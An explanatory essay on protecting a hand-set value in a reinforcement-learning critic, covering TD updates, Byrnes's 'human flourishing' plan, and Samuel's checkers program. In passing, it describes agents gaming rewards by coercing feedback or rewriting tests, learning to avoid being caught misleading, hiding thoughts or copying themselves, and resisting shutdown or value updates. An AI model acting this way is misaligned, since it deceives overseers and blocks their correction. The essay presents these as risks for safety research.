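# Freezing or gating value updates on a concept whose value was set by hand in model-based reinforcement learning

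## How a value set by hand is changed by later learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in as much numerical reward as possible. A model-based agent also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to compare courses of action before taking one. It also learns estimates of how good various situations are, and these guide its choices. Because the estimates are stored as numbers, a designer can in principle choose one thing the agent knows about and set its value very high by hand, but ordinary learning will then begin to change that value.

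To protect a value set by hand, the designer can freeze the parameters that encode it, so that learning never changes them, or gate them, so that only some updates get through. Either way, the agent's model of the world keeps changing, so the protected value may end up attached to something other than what the designer chose.

Designers may want to set a value by hand because they distrust the reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes an agent whose reward depends on human feedback and who can raise its score by forcing people to give good feedback. Scoring well on a reward function in ways its designer did not intend is called specification gaming. Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI built on brain-like learning, argues that the longer value learning runs, the more closely the agent's values fit the reward function, including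 its loopholes. One remedy he considers is to set a high value by hand for a concept such as "human flourishing" and protect it from later learning.

### The parts of the agent

The world model is learned. It represents the agent's situation and predicts what will happen. The reward function is fixed code that scores what actually happens. The value function, or critic, is learned and estimates how much future reward will follow from a state, thought or plan. A planner proposes actions or plans and favours those the critic scores highly.

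Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and would not exist without it. The agent, however, chooses actions based on values. A state that gives no immediate reward can have a high value because high-reward states usually follow it. A designer who edits the critic therefore changes what drives the agent's behaviour but not the rewards the critic is learning to predict. This mismatch causes the problems described below.

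*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language agent with all these parts, trained on household tasks in a text environment, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward is 1 for finishing within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the critic's value for a state estimates the probability of success. The critic's values made a real difference in one test, where a fixed policy suggested four actions at each step. The agent succeeded in 56.9% of games when it took the majority choice, and in 66.4% when the world model predicted the result of each action and the agent took the one whose predicted result the critic scored highest.

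Byrnes distinguishes between learning facts and learning values, two processes that run side by side. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala updates their world model without wanting anything new, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it acquires a desire. Byrnes thinks stopping the learning of facts is out of the question, since a capable agent has to keep finding out how the world works, so only the learning of values is a candidate for stopping.

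### Value as a weighted sum

A concept, in what follows, is a pattern of activity in the world model that stands for one kind of thing, such as the moon. Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* (2023) borrows the word "valence" from psychology for the value that the critic gives to a thought or concept, and proposes that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of contributions from its pieces. The thought of a teddy bear on your bed draws on your feelings about that bear, about teddy bears in general, about fuzzy things and about things on your bed. In symbols:

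V = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is how strongly concept i is active in the present thought (0 if it is absent), and wᵢ is the critic's weight for that concept. Suppose the moon has weight 10, the garden 1 and cold −2. The thought of looking at the moon from a cold garden, with all three concepts fully active, has value 10 + 1 − 2 = 9. A high weight on the moon raises the value of every thought with the moon in it, even those the designer didn't have in mind.

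Sutton and Barto use the same form, with "features" in place of concepts, and acknowledge that its main defect is that it can't represent interactions between features. When a controller balances a pole on a cart, a high angular velocity is bad if the pole is already leaning far over and good if the pole is righting itself. No single weight on velocity can capture both cases, so the designer has to add a feature for the combination of angle and velocity. Human valence also has cases that fit the additive form poorly. People who dislike something tend to like the thought that it is about to end, even though the disliked concept is active in that thought. In a 2026 revision, Byrnes limits the linear claim to the brain's learned guess at valence, which innate drives can override, and admits to being unsure of some details. The additive model is a simplification, but it is enough to show how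 overwriting works.

### The update

The critic learns by comparing successive estimates. The comparison yields the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward just received is r, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Sutton and Barto illustrate the TD error with a drive home in which the "reward" is minutes elapsed and γ is 1. You leave the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later you reach the car, see rain, and expect 35 minutes more. The TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, and you can correct your original estimate before you get home.

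The TD update then moves each weight by a fraction of the error, in proportion to how active its concept was:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α δ xᵢ

The fraction α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, the office estimate rises from 30 to 31. A concept absent from the thought has xᵢ = 0, so its weight does not change.

Now write a value of 10 onto the moon. To keep the arithmetic clean, let the moon be the only active concept, with x = 1, and let each visit end at once with reward 0. Nothing follows, so V(next) is 0 and the TD error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. One tenth of that comes off the weight, leaving 9. The next visit has an error of −9 and leaves 8.1. Each visit multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after n visits the value is

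10 × 0.9ⁿ

which is 4.8 after 7 visits and below 1 after 22. Had each visit paid a reward of 3, the value would have settled at 3 instead. The starting number has no bearing on where the process ends.

A smaller learning rate only slows the loss of the hand-set value. At a rate of 0.01, the value takes about 69 visits to halve. If the critic keeps a plain average of the rewards it has received, the hand-set value disappears on the first visit. Sutton and Barto state the general condition that learning can overcome any starting point only if the successive learning rates add up to infinity. Halving the rate at every visit (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on) breaks this condition, since those rates add up to only 0.2. This acts as a kind of gradual freeze, and the moon's value settles at about 8.1.

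The textbook recommends setting initial values by hand to encourage early exploration, a use that depends on later learning erasing those values. In a test problem with ten possible actions, whose true values cluster around 0, Sutton and Barto start every estimate at 5. The reward from any action falls short of that estimate, so the learner lowers the estimate and switches to another action, trying all ten before the estimates converge. They call this a simple trick and note that the push to explore is temporary. A designer who sets a value by hand to create a lasting preference needs that value to persist instead.

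A high value also decays faster because the planner seeks out thoughts and situations that contain the concept, and each visit is another chance to correct the value. A very low value may last much longer, since the planner avoids the concept and the value doesn't get corrected. (Similarly, Byrnes avoids cigarettes because the desire cannot form without the experience.) The visits can also be imagined. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent whose critic learns from trajectories that the world model generates. If that world model correctly predicts no reward from the moon, imagined visits will lower the moon's value even when the agent is nowhere near it.

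### Freezing and gating

Each weight can have its own learning rate, αᵢ. Sutton and Barto mention a scheme, proposed to improve accuracy, that gives each feature a different rate. Freezing a weight means setting its αᵢ to zero permanently. The remaining weights, called the free weights, continue to learn. In the example, the moon stays at 10 after 22 visits or any larger number.

The simplest version freezes the entire critic after a set time. Byrnes considers this too crude because there may be no good time to stop. He suspects that an agent would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since getting caught is more directly linked to other people's reactions. In that case, the values would be wrong from the first update, and freezing the critic early would preserve the wrong values.

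A gate multiplies the update by a further factor:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + gᵢ α δ xᵢ

The factor gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a stated condition. If gᵢ is always 1, learning proceeds as usual, and if it is always 0, the value is frozen. A gate may also reduce any update that exceeds a limit.

Whether a gate preserves a hand-set value depends on how it restricts updates. If the gate on the moon opens at one visit in ten, the value still falls below 1, but after 220 visits instead of 22. If the gate instead limits each update to 0.05, the value falls in a straight line and reaches 1 after 180 visits. Both gates slow the loss without preventing it, because the errors all have the same sign and the small changes accumulate. By contrast, a gate that blocks any update that would take the weight below 8 keeps it at 8 or above indefinitely. So a gate protects a value permanently only if it limits the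 total change, or if the updates it allows do not keep moving the value in one direction.

Working systems already use gates, though for other purposes. Gao and colleagues use one to make their critic more accurate. The critic learns partly from the world model's predictions, and the gate controls how much those predictions count. The critic ranked pairs of actions correctly only 53% of the time when their scores were close, compared with 71% for the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps, so the gate gives more weight to gaps of a size that earlier real outcomes had confirmed. The critic still learns mainly from real outcomes, so a value written into it by hand would presumably fade much as the moon's does.

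### What the designer wants to hold constant

"Protecting the value of the moon" is ambiguous, and a method can succeed on one reading while it fails on another.

Freezing a concept's weight preserves its hand-set value in the narrowest sense, since the weight itself cannot change. But the planner acts on the value of whole thoughts, and free weights that are active in the same thoughts can cancel the frozen one. For example, if the moon's weight is frozen at 10 and the weight on cold drops from −2 to −9, the thought of the moon from a cold garden falls in value from 9 to 2.

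If a designer therefore fixes the total value of every thought that contains the concept at, say, 10, the critic will score a terrible plan involving the moon as highly as a good one. A minimum score is more sensible, but the critic will still give the same score to all plans that would otherwise fall below the minimum.

An agent's choices depend on how its values rank against each other. An agent that values the moon at 10 and later learns to value something else at 15 will usually pursue the latter, even though the moon's value hasn't changed. Byrnes asks that the inserted desire never fade and that no other desire become comparably strong. He expects value learning to continue, with limits on the size of its updates so that nothing outcompetes the inserted goal. Capping each of the other values may not be enough, because values add. If the cap is 3, a thought containing four concepts at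 the cap still scores 12, which is more than the moon's 10. The protected value also raises the values of situations that lead to it. With γ at 0.9, a situation that always leads straight to the moon will approach a value of 9 solely because of what follows it. Some of this increase is useful, since the agent needs to value the steps towards its goal, but it brings their values close to that of the goal itself.

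Every case of freezing or gating therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the protection holds, and if so, whether it holds for the weight, for whole thoughts or for the rank. The second is what happens when the world model changes, since a freeze fixes wᵢ but not xᵢ. If the activity that used to represent the moon comes to represent street lamps, the weight of 10 now applies to street lamps, and the designer has switched off the update that would have corrected the mistake.

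## Byrnes's proposal to set and protect a value for "human flourishing"

In 2023 Byrnes published a plan for assigning a high value to the concept "human flourishing" in a future AI, and in 2025 he described how to protect that value from later learning. The plan is for what he calls brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns by methods similar to the brain's. Nobody has built one, but Byrnes expects it to use model-based reinforcement learning, with a separate world model, critic and reward function. He offered the plan as the least bad one he knew, something to try if somebody published a dangerous algorithm of this kind tomorrow, and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

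### The moon-lover

Byrnes introduces the plan with a thought experiment. The person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and this affects you so strongly that you become devoted to it. You look at the moon more often. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer as an astronaut, and you would fiercely oppose a villain who planned to blow the moon up. On Byrnes's account, all these preferences come from a change to one entry in your value function, which changed the value of every thought with the moon in it.

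The thought of the villain also fits the additive model poorly. Byrnes suggests that this thought has two stages, with the moon present and then absent, and that the brain responds to the change between them, somewhat as the TD error does. If the moon is worth 10 and its absence 0, the change is −10. He is unsure of the details, but the plan depends on something like this being true, because an AI that values human flourishing has to dislike the thought of it ending.

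Calling the moon good is odd, because the moon is neither an action you can do nor a state of the world you can bring about. A clever person who loves the moon would notice this, but Byrnes doesn't expect the preference to disappear, because any chain of reasons for doing something has to end in a thought that simply seems good or bad. If someone tells you to put pebbles in your ears because there are none in them, you are unmoved, since nothing in the argument seems good to you. The thought of the moon does seem good to the moon-lover, and if the moon's value is high enough, it will eventually shape their plans and even their philosophy.

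### Finding the concept and setting its value

The first difficulty is timing the edit, because the agent must understand human flourishing before anyone can attach a value to the concept, but must not yet be capable enough to resist. Byrnes would first train the agent simply to be capable. He hopes it would learn the concept long before it was able and willing to hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself, and he would set the value in that interval. Designers could improve their chances by confining the agent, or by starting with training in which it only predicts what it observes.

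The designers then have to find the concept in a world model that has no labels. Byrnes suggests showing the agent videos and recording which of its neurons are active when someone says the words "human flourishing". Those neurons might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video, so the designers check them by studying when else they become active and what they connect to. The agent must also have learned that videos, unlike the world around it, are not real, which might take some training in a robot body.

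Byrnes chose human flourishing partly because it is relatively easy to find. One alternative is "I am being corrigible and helpful" (corrigible means willing to accept correction). Designers would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful to find that concept, and they can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is sincere. Another alternative is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes has no idea what a world that satisfied it would look like, so he doubts that an agent could match real situations to it.

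In 2026 Byrnes described the limits of such checking in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. A world model would have millions of entries, and understanding a single one may take careful study. The agent would also keep learning as it ran, so designers would have to pause it repeatedly to keep their understanding current, while a less careful competitor let its agent run at full speed. Byrnes's plan needs only one concept, so the number of entries matters less for it than for interpretability in general. Continued learning is the more serious problem for the plan, because neurons that were correctly identified on the day of the edit may stand for something else a year later.

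Once the designers are satisfied with the candidate, they edit the critic to give this pattern of activity an extremely high value. Byrnes adds that they might also set the value of everything else to zero, to be safe.

### Why the other values cannot stay at zero

An agent that valued only human flourishing might let its battery run down. In principle, it could reason that a charged battery would eventually help people flourish, and the combined thought would then have a high value. Byrnes thinks an omniscient agent could rely on such reasoning alone, but a real one probably could not. A real agent also needs to assign value to useful steps, such as charging the battery. These values work as a cache, so once the agent has worked out that charging the battery helps, it doesn't have to work it out again.

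He therefore suggests letting the old values decay gradually while the agent learns to value whatever serves the new goal. For example, if keeping a to-do list often helps bring about something the agent values, the list acquires some value too. Because the old values fade slowly, the agent isn't left without guidance while it forms replacements.

The TD update can do this job, but if the reward function doesn't reward human flourishing, the update will also reduce the value set on human flourishing itself, as it did with the moon. So the designers have to exempt human flourishing from the update, or the useful steps will lose their new values as well. The 2023 plan left this mostly implicit. When a reader asked about it, Byrnes explained that he had designed the scenario to have more or less no process that edits the agent's desires, apart from the one intervention.

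Another risk is that the means could displace the end. The critic stores only one kind of value and has no separate label for final goals, so an agent reflecting on what it cares about might settle on a means, such as its to-do lists. Byrnes replies that a means usually ends up with less value than the end it serves, which gives human flourishing a decent chance of prevailing, though he admits it might not. He mainly hopes the agent's regard for human flourishing won't disappear entirely.

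### Why Byrnes wants to limit updates

Byrnes's argument for locking a hand-set value assumes that the reward function has loopholes. If the reward function perfectly captured what people want, letting updates move the value towards the one implied by the reward function would do no harm.

An agent gets better at finding unintended ways to earn reward as its world model and critic improve. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares this process to a river finding its way to the sea. A designer can block one route, but the learning algorithm still favors higher reward and may find another that nobody foresaw. For example, if the reward is based on signs of happiness and distress instead of human feedback, the agent might alter people so that they show more happiness and less distress.

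*Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of Byrnes's working concepts, gives a simpler example. A program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Today's developers usually respond by switching the agent off, fixing the reward function or training environment, and starting again. Byrnes accepts that this works well for now, but he expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, and by then it is too late to add a lock.

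Limiting updates doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because values can also go wrong by failing to change. Byrnes uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where the critic's values misguide the agent in situations unlike those it learned from. Learned values can differ sharply from reward. For example, some people avoid an addictive drug because they dislike the idea of taking it, although their reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids and so brings their reward function into line with their values. A programmer would be alarmed to see an agent change its reward function in this way if they trusted that function, but relieved if they distrusted it and had set a better value by hand.

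The case for a lock therefore depends on the hand-set value being a better guide than the reward function. Byrnes argues by example that reward functions are weak, inviting readers to propose one for human well-being so that he can explain how an agent would game it. The examples make the danger plausible, but they don't show that every reward function must fail or how much value learning is too much. Byrnes also treats the question as open, since his 2026 revision names the design of better reward functions as a research priority.

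### The lock and the cap on rival values

In August 2025, Byrnes described two ways to protect the value. The designers could switch off value learning altogether or, more realistically in his view, patch the learning algorithm so that the value never fades and no competing value becomes comparably strong.

The patch fits the 2023 plan better than turning off all value learning, which would prevent the agent from ever acquiring the new values on useful steps that Byrnes considers necessary. The patch lets those values form but limits their size. Byrnes doesn't specify what counts as "comparably strong".

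The agent might also protect the value. Anyone who wants something to happen in the distant future has a reason to keep wanting it, because otherwise they may stop working towards it. Byrnes imagines a man midway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would leave him content with the world as it is. An AI in the same position could avoid experiences that would change its values, or alter its own learning rates. It could also build a way to inspect each update and undo it before it took effect. Byrnes calls this tendency a very strong default but not inevitable, since people often accept changes in their values and see those changes as growing wiser.

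Byrnes uses similar reasoning to answer the worry that the agent would deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that the moon is a paper disc taped to the ceiling, because they judge that plan by their present values, and it does nothing for the moon. A reader of the 2023 plan objected that the same mechanism protects mistaken values. Someone who already takes the paper disc for the moon will judge any correction by a value function that counts the disc, so giving up a moon that is easy to guard for one far out of reach will seem like a loss. Protecting the value from updates has this drawback whether the designers or the agent does it, because it also preserves any mistake the designers made in choosing which concept to attach the value to.

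### Why not stop all value learning at a fixed time?

Freezing the whole critic after a set time, which Byrnes considers too crude, resembles early stopping, a standard technique for training models on noisy data. A model tends to learn the real pattern before the noise, so stopping at the right moment keeps the pattern and leaves out most of the noise.

For this to work on values, the agent would have to learn what the designers intended before it learned the loopholes. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that this might happen, because a good model of human values could be simpler than a model of the flawed process that produces the feedback. Byrnes is sceptical. He gives the example of an agent that learns not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them. Both lessons require the agent to represent what another person believes, so he sees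 no reason to think the honest one is simpler. Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as adding noise or penalising large weights, depend on the same assumption, so they would fail too.

Setting a value by hand avoids this problem for the chosen concept, since its value no longer depends on what the agent happened to learn first from the reward function. Byrnes also prefers protections that block some updates and allow others, such as his cap on rival values and the one in his theory of human social feelings, where learning depends on whether other people are present.

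None of these proposals stops the agent from learning facts. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to continue learning after its designers release it, and he compares the designers to parents, who can choose the environment in which a child grows up but not the world the child eventually lives in. Locking a value doesn't lock the agent's behaviour, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. An agent with a fixed value on human flourishing that discovers a new cause of disease will change its plans without any change in the critic. Designers want this flexibility, but it requires letting the world model change while the value stays locked.

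### The cost in capability

Byrnes concedes that limiting value learning for safety might make an agent somewhat less capable, depending on how the agent gets its results. Some of its competence comes from predicting where each plan will lead, and these predictions can improve as the agent learns facts, even if its values stay the same. The rest comes from habits and learned values that store the results of earlier predictions. If the agent needs new values, Byrnes thinks designers can probably keep them too weak to outweigh the protected one. He concludes that the approach is compatible with very powerful AI.

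Weak values should be able to guide much of an agent's behavior. When an agent chooses between two ways of charging its battery, it picks the one that scores higher, so small values can settle the choice as well as large ones. But if the agent also predicts slightly different amounts of human flourishing for the two options, that difference is multiplied by an enormous weight and will decide the choice, even if it is only a prediction error.

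Foresight only partly substitutes for learned values. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's reward system, observes that people seldom follow a plan through to its final rewards. They look a few steps ahead and estimate how good the resulting situation is, much as game-playing programs do. The household agent that Gao and colleagues built looks one action ahead before its critic scores the result. An agent like this needs accurate values for the states where its predictions stop. If it takes on a new kind of task, some of those values will have to change, and too tight a cap on value changes could leave it pursuing outcomes it has misjudged, even if it plans well.

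### What Wentworth and Herd would hold fixed

Wentworth proposed a similar edit in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that training will produce an AI that forms concepts matching human ones and contains a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever target it is given. The designers find the concept they want as a goal, find the search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept.

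Byrnes sees structure as the main difference between his view and Wentworth's. He expects programmers to code beliefs and desires as separate parts of the agent, so designers will know where to look for the values. Wentworth expects both to emerge inside a single learned structure, so designers would first have to discover where the goal is stored.

Wentworth would hold the target of the outermost search fixed. A search for ways to help people may start smaller searches, such as one for a way to get electricity, each with its own temporary target. A useful step therefore doesn't need to acquire a lasting value that might later compete with the main goal.

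Byrnes expects designers to reset the target regularly while the system trains, even when the search process is only partly formed, and doesn't propose locking it. If the designers in the moon example restored the value to 10 after every seventh visit, it would still fall to 4.8 before each reset. But because they have to find the concept again each time, they can follow it if the AI has begun to represent it differently, which they couldn't do by freezing a weight. Each reset requires reliable interpretability and a pause in the system's operation, and Byrnes expects less careful competitors not to pause.

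One commenter doubted that a search could be redirected so easily, because efficient searches depend on shortcuts that suit a particular goal. The chess program Stockfish evaluates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, its stock of solved endgames would be useless. In answer to a similar objection, Wentworth said that an AI can generate new shortcuts by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance between two points, which is a rough guide to the route between them. Byrnes's plan faces a similar difficulty, because values the agent learned while pursuing earlier goals may serve human flourishing poorly. He therefore wants those values to decay and new ones to replace them.

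Herd's proposal is closer to Byrnes's because it also relies on a separate critic whose weights people can edit. The designers would prompt a trained system with a phrase like "think about human flourishing" and then press a "set value to max" button. This would raise the weights into the critic from all the concepts active at that moment, presumably including any irrelevant ones. Herd expects the new value to guide the system's planning and, over time, to train new habits.

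Herd's account includes no mechanism for keeping the value at its maximum afterwards. Herd lists changes in values and changes in representations among the problems the method doesn't address, and worries about what the system will come to value once it is out of human control. Byrnes's lock would address part of this problem, but it would apply only to the critic. In a discussion of the proposal, Herd noted that people acting out of habit may not consult the critic until after they act, if at all. A designer who locks the critic's value would still need to keep the agent's habits from drifting away from it.

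Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan since 2023, mainly because of what may happen to the concept as the agent learns more, but he has not abandoned it. His 2025 review of the year, *My AGI safety research*, still lists intervening directly on an AI's desires as one of two broad routes to a solution. In May 2026, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he was still looking for a concept defined well enough to install.

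## Samuel's checkers program: a fixed weight on piece advantage

Byrnes's lock is a proposal for machines that don't exist yet, but a checkers program had a simple version of it in the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program learned to evaluate positions while one weight in its evaluation stayed where he had set it. That weight was on piece advantage, meaning how far ahead the program was in pieces. Samuel, who worked at IBM, wanted to know whether a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it, and he found that it could after eight to ten hours of machine time.

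### How the program scored a position

To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, and as many as twenty when captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each line of play, then worked backwards, assuming it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. The resulting score for the current position is called the backed-up score.

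The program computed its scores with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, essentially the weighted sum from the moon example. Each term compared the two sides on one feature of the board and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. Samuel supplied 38 terms. Of these, 27 were simple, such as the number of men in the centre or the number of squares a side could move to. The rest combined two simple terms, such as mobility and control of the centre, so they could represent some interactions that a plain sum misses. The program used 16 terms at a time and kept 22 in reserve. After every move it put a mark against the least useful active term, and it moved a term with eight marks to the back of the reserve list.

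A separate routine computed piece advantage, which was not one of the 38 terms, and the learning procedure never altered its weight. The routine counted a king as worth one and a half ordinary men and made even trades more attractive to the side that was ahead. Samuel called the sign of this term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose all your pieces, and learning would make it better at that game.

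The program needed such an instruction because it had no reward function. A player wins at checkers when the opponent can't move, but this happens only once a game, so Samuel tested for it separately and left it out of the polynomial. He used piece advantage as a proxy for winning. Sutton and Barto describe the program's goal as improving its piece advantage, which in checkers correlates closely with winning. Samuel's locked value therefore did part of a reward function's job, whereas Byrnes wants a lock to protect a value from a reward function he distrusts.

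### Learning from delta

On each turn the program saved its score for the current position. After its own move and the opponent's reply, it computed the backed-up score of the new position and subtracted the saved one. Samuel called this difference delta. It is the TD error without a reward term or discounting. If a position scores 20 and the search one turn later returns 35, delta is 15. The earlier score was too low, so terms that contributed positively to it should have counted for more.

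The program could use the fixed weight to train the others. Suppose it controls the centre, and a move later its search finds a way to win a piece. The piece-advantage term then raises the backed-up score, so delta is positive and control of the centre gets some of the credit. Samuel strengthened this effect by doubling the correction whenever a change in piece advantage had contributed to delta.

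The program used the corrections to adjust the coefficients indirectly. For each term, it kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta. At first, each correction moved the correlation a sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the signs agreed, or towards −1 if they didn't, and the steps became smaller as the term was used more. The program then converted the correlations into coefficients that were powers of two, so modest differences in correlation produced very large differences in the coefficients. After 42 games in one series, the top term had a correlation of 0.45 and a coefficient of 2¹⁸, while a term with a correlation of 0.10 had a coefficient of 2⁴, about 16,000 times smaller. A negative correlation reversed the sign of the coefficient.

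The program also gated its updates, making no changes when delta fell below a minimum size. Samuel added this rule to keep minor fluctuations from disturbing the coefficients, and it applied to all the learned terms.

### The test games

For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted the coefficients of its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept its own fixed for a whole game. Beta took over Alpha's polynomial whenever Alpha won. Each loss earned Alpha a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero. Samuel admitted that this was drastic. He pictured learning as a climb towards the highest of many peaks, and he meant the reset to move the program off a lower one.

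The first series ran to 28 games and started from 16 arbitrarily chosen terms with equal weights.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 |

Alpha's five losses in the last seven games don't necessarily mean it was getting worse, because Beta inherited every polynomial that had beaten it. Human opponents are a better guide. The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games, but fairly good amateurs who faced it during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

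The learned part of the evaluation was very unstable. At least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign. The weight on piece advantage was fixed, so its sign could not change. If the program had adjusted that weight too, the sign might have flipped, and the program would have started learning to give its pieces away.

Samuel traced the instability to several causes and changed the program accordingly:

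- Bad moves by the opponent made Alpha's earlier positions look better than they were, so he made the corrections for a positive delta less drastic and applied them to fewer terms.
- New terms rose to the top on too little evidence, so the program now replaced a term every 32 moves instead of every eight.
- The minimum on delta gave credit to spectacular moves and none to the quiet ones that had prepared them. The program now waited, comparing positions further and further apart, until delta passed the minimum.
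- A single lucky win could hand Beta a bad polynomial, so Alpha now had to win a majority of games first.

In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The results of the two series aren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting new polynomials for some of the second. The coefficients did become steadier, though, and began to settle after about 31 games. Around game 13 or 14, the program corrected many terms that had started with the wrong sign. It could not have corrected the sign of piece advantage, whose weight was fixed, so Samuel had to get that one right himself.

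In an earlier version of the program, Samuel froze every coefficient. He chose four terms, including piece advantage, and fixed their weights after testing several sets of values against the moves of checkers masters in recorded games. The program then learned only by storing positions with their backed-up scores, eventually about 53,000 of them, which let it search further ahead when a stored position came up again. It learned to play a very good opening and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. The version with adjustable coefficients played weak openings but a good middle game. Stored positions rarely come up in the middle game, so the earlier version depended there on its general evaluation, which couldn't improve because it was frozen. The two versions also differed in how many terms they used and in what they stored, so the comparison doesn't isolate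 the effect of freezing, but it fits Byrnes's reasons for not wanting to freeze a whole critic.

### Could the learned weights cancel the fixed one?

Sutton and Barto point out a weakness in this method. TD learning makes each position's score agree with the scores that follow it, but the scores must also be tied to the positions' true values, normally by reward or by a fixed value for the end of the game. Samuel's learning procedure had neither. An evaluation that gave every position the same score would be consistent, since delta would always be zero, but it would be useless for choosing moves.

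Samuel observed in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as a count of the squares on the board, which never changes. He wrote that forcing it to include piece advantage prevents this. But Sutton and Barto think the large fixed weight may make a useless evaluation less likely without ruling it out, because the adjustable weights could cancel its effect. The next section gives the algebra for this cancellation.

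Samuel believed that resetting the leading coefficient to zero freed the program from a local maximum. Sutton and Barto think it may instead have moved the program away from evaluations that were consistent but had little to do with winning. Play would improve after a reset under either explanation, and the published coefficients aren't enough to tell which is right. Evidence that the program had come to give very different positions nearly the same score would favour Sutton and Barto's explanation.

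Completely cancelling the piece-advantage term looks difficult with the other terms Samuel supplied. Most of them count pieces in particular places or formations, such as men in the centre or pieces with empty squares around them, and no obvious combination of them equals the total piece advantage in every position. Partial cancellation is much easier, and freezing the weight on piece advantage does not prevent it. If the program tends to have more men in the centre when it is ahead, a negative weight on men in the centre will offset some of the value of being ahead.

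The contests between Alpha and Beta gave some protection because they depended on results. A player with a nearly constant evaluation would presumably lose and collect three black marks, and the program would then set that player's largest learned coefficient to zero. If the learned terms had been offsetting the fixed weight, this would remove the largest single offset. But the program only took this step after several losses, and the same drift could then start again.

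### Programs that learned what pieces are worth

Later programs show that a designer doesn't have to fix the value of pieces. Beal and Smith (1997) used TD learning to find the relative values of chess pieces, with an evaluation based only on material. After about 2,000 games of self-play, the learned values performed at least as well as those usually given in chess books for beginners, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. In a 1998 discussion recorded in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, Don Beal said that the pieces settled into a consistent order after around 500 games, although their values kept moving erratically. The approach also worked in shogi, or Japanese chess, according to the thesis *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. Shogi has no standard set of piece values that a designer could have used.

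Osman and Mańdziuk, in *TD-GAC*, came closest to repeating Samuel's experiment without fixing the weight on piece advantage. They took 22 of his simpler terms, let the program learn the weight on piece advantage along with the rest, and trained it to play give-away checkers. They fixed the value of a win at 100, a loss at −100 and a draw at 0, and kept every other score between −99 and 99, to tie the evaluation to the aim of the game. A constant evaluation would therefore have produced errors at the end of every decisive game.

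Give-away checkers is also a game in which a hand-set value could easily have been wrong. Osman and Mańdziuk explain that a player with a single king left can easily be forced to capture all the opponent's pieces and so lose, even though having fewer pieces seems like an obvious advantage when the aim is to lose them all. Their best players scored about 75% against opponents with random weights and 57% against strong ones. They didn't train a version with a fixed piece weight for comparison, so these results show that the program could do without one, but not whether leaving it out improved play.

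Osman and Mańdziuk tested a form of gating in which some players updated their weights after every game and others only after a loss or a draw. Once training had moved on to stronger opponents, the players that skipped updates after wins scored between 53% and 57% against strong test opponents, compared with 43% to 48% for those that always updated. They suggest that a win often means only that the opponent was weak, so learning from it can mislead. Samuel had softened his corrections for a positive delta for much the same reason. Both gates improved learning by filtering out poor evidence, but neither was meant to keep a particular weight near a chosen value.

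AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had no term for material. Its neural network estimated the result of the game from the board. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined versions of the network saved over a million training steps and, for each one, found the piece values that best predicted its evaluations from the difference in piece counts alone. The network learned most of what it would know about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and by 128,000 steps the fitted values were close to the conventional ones.

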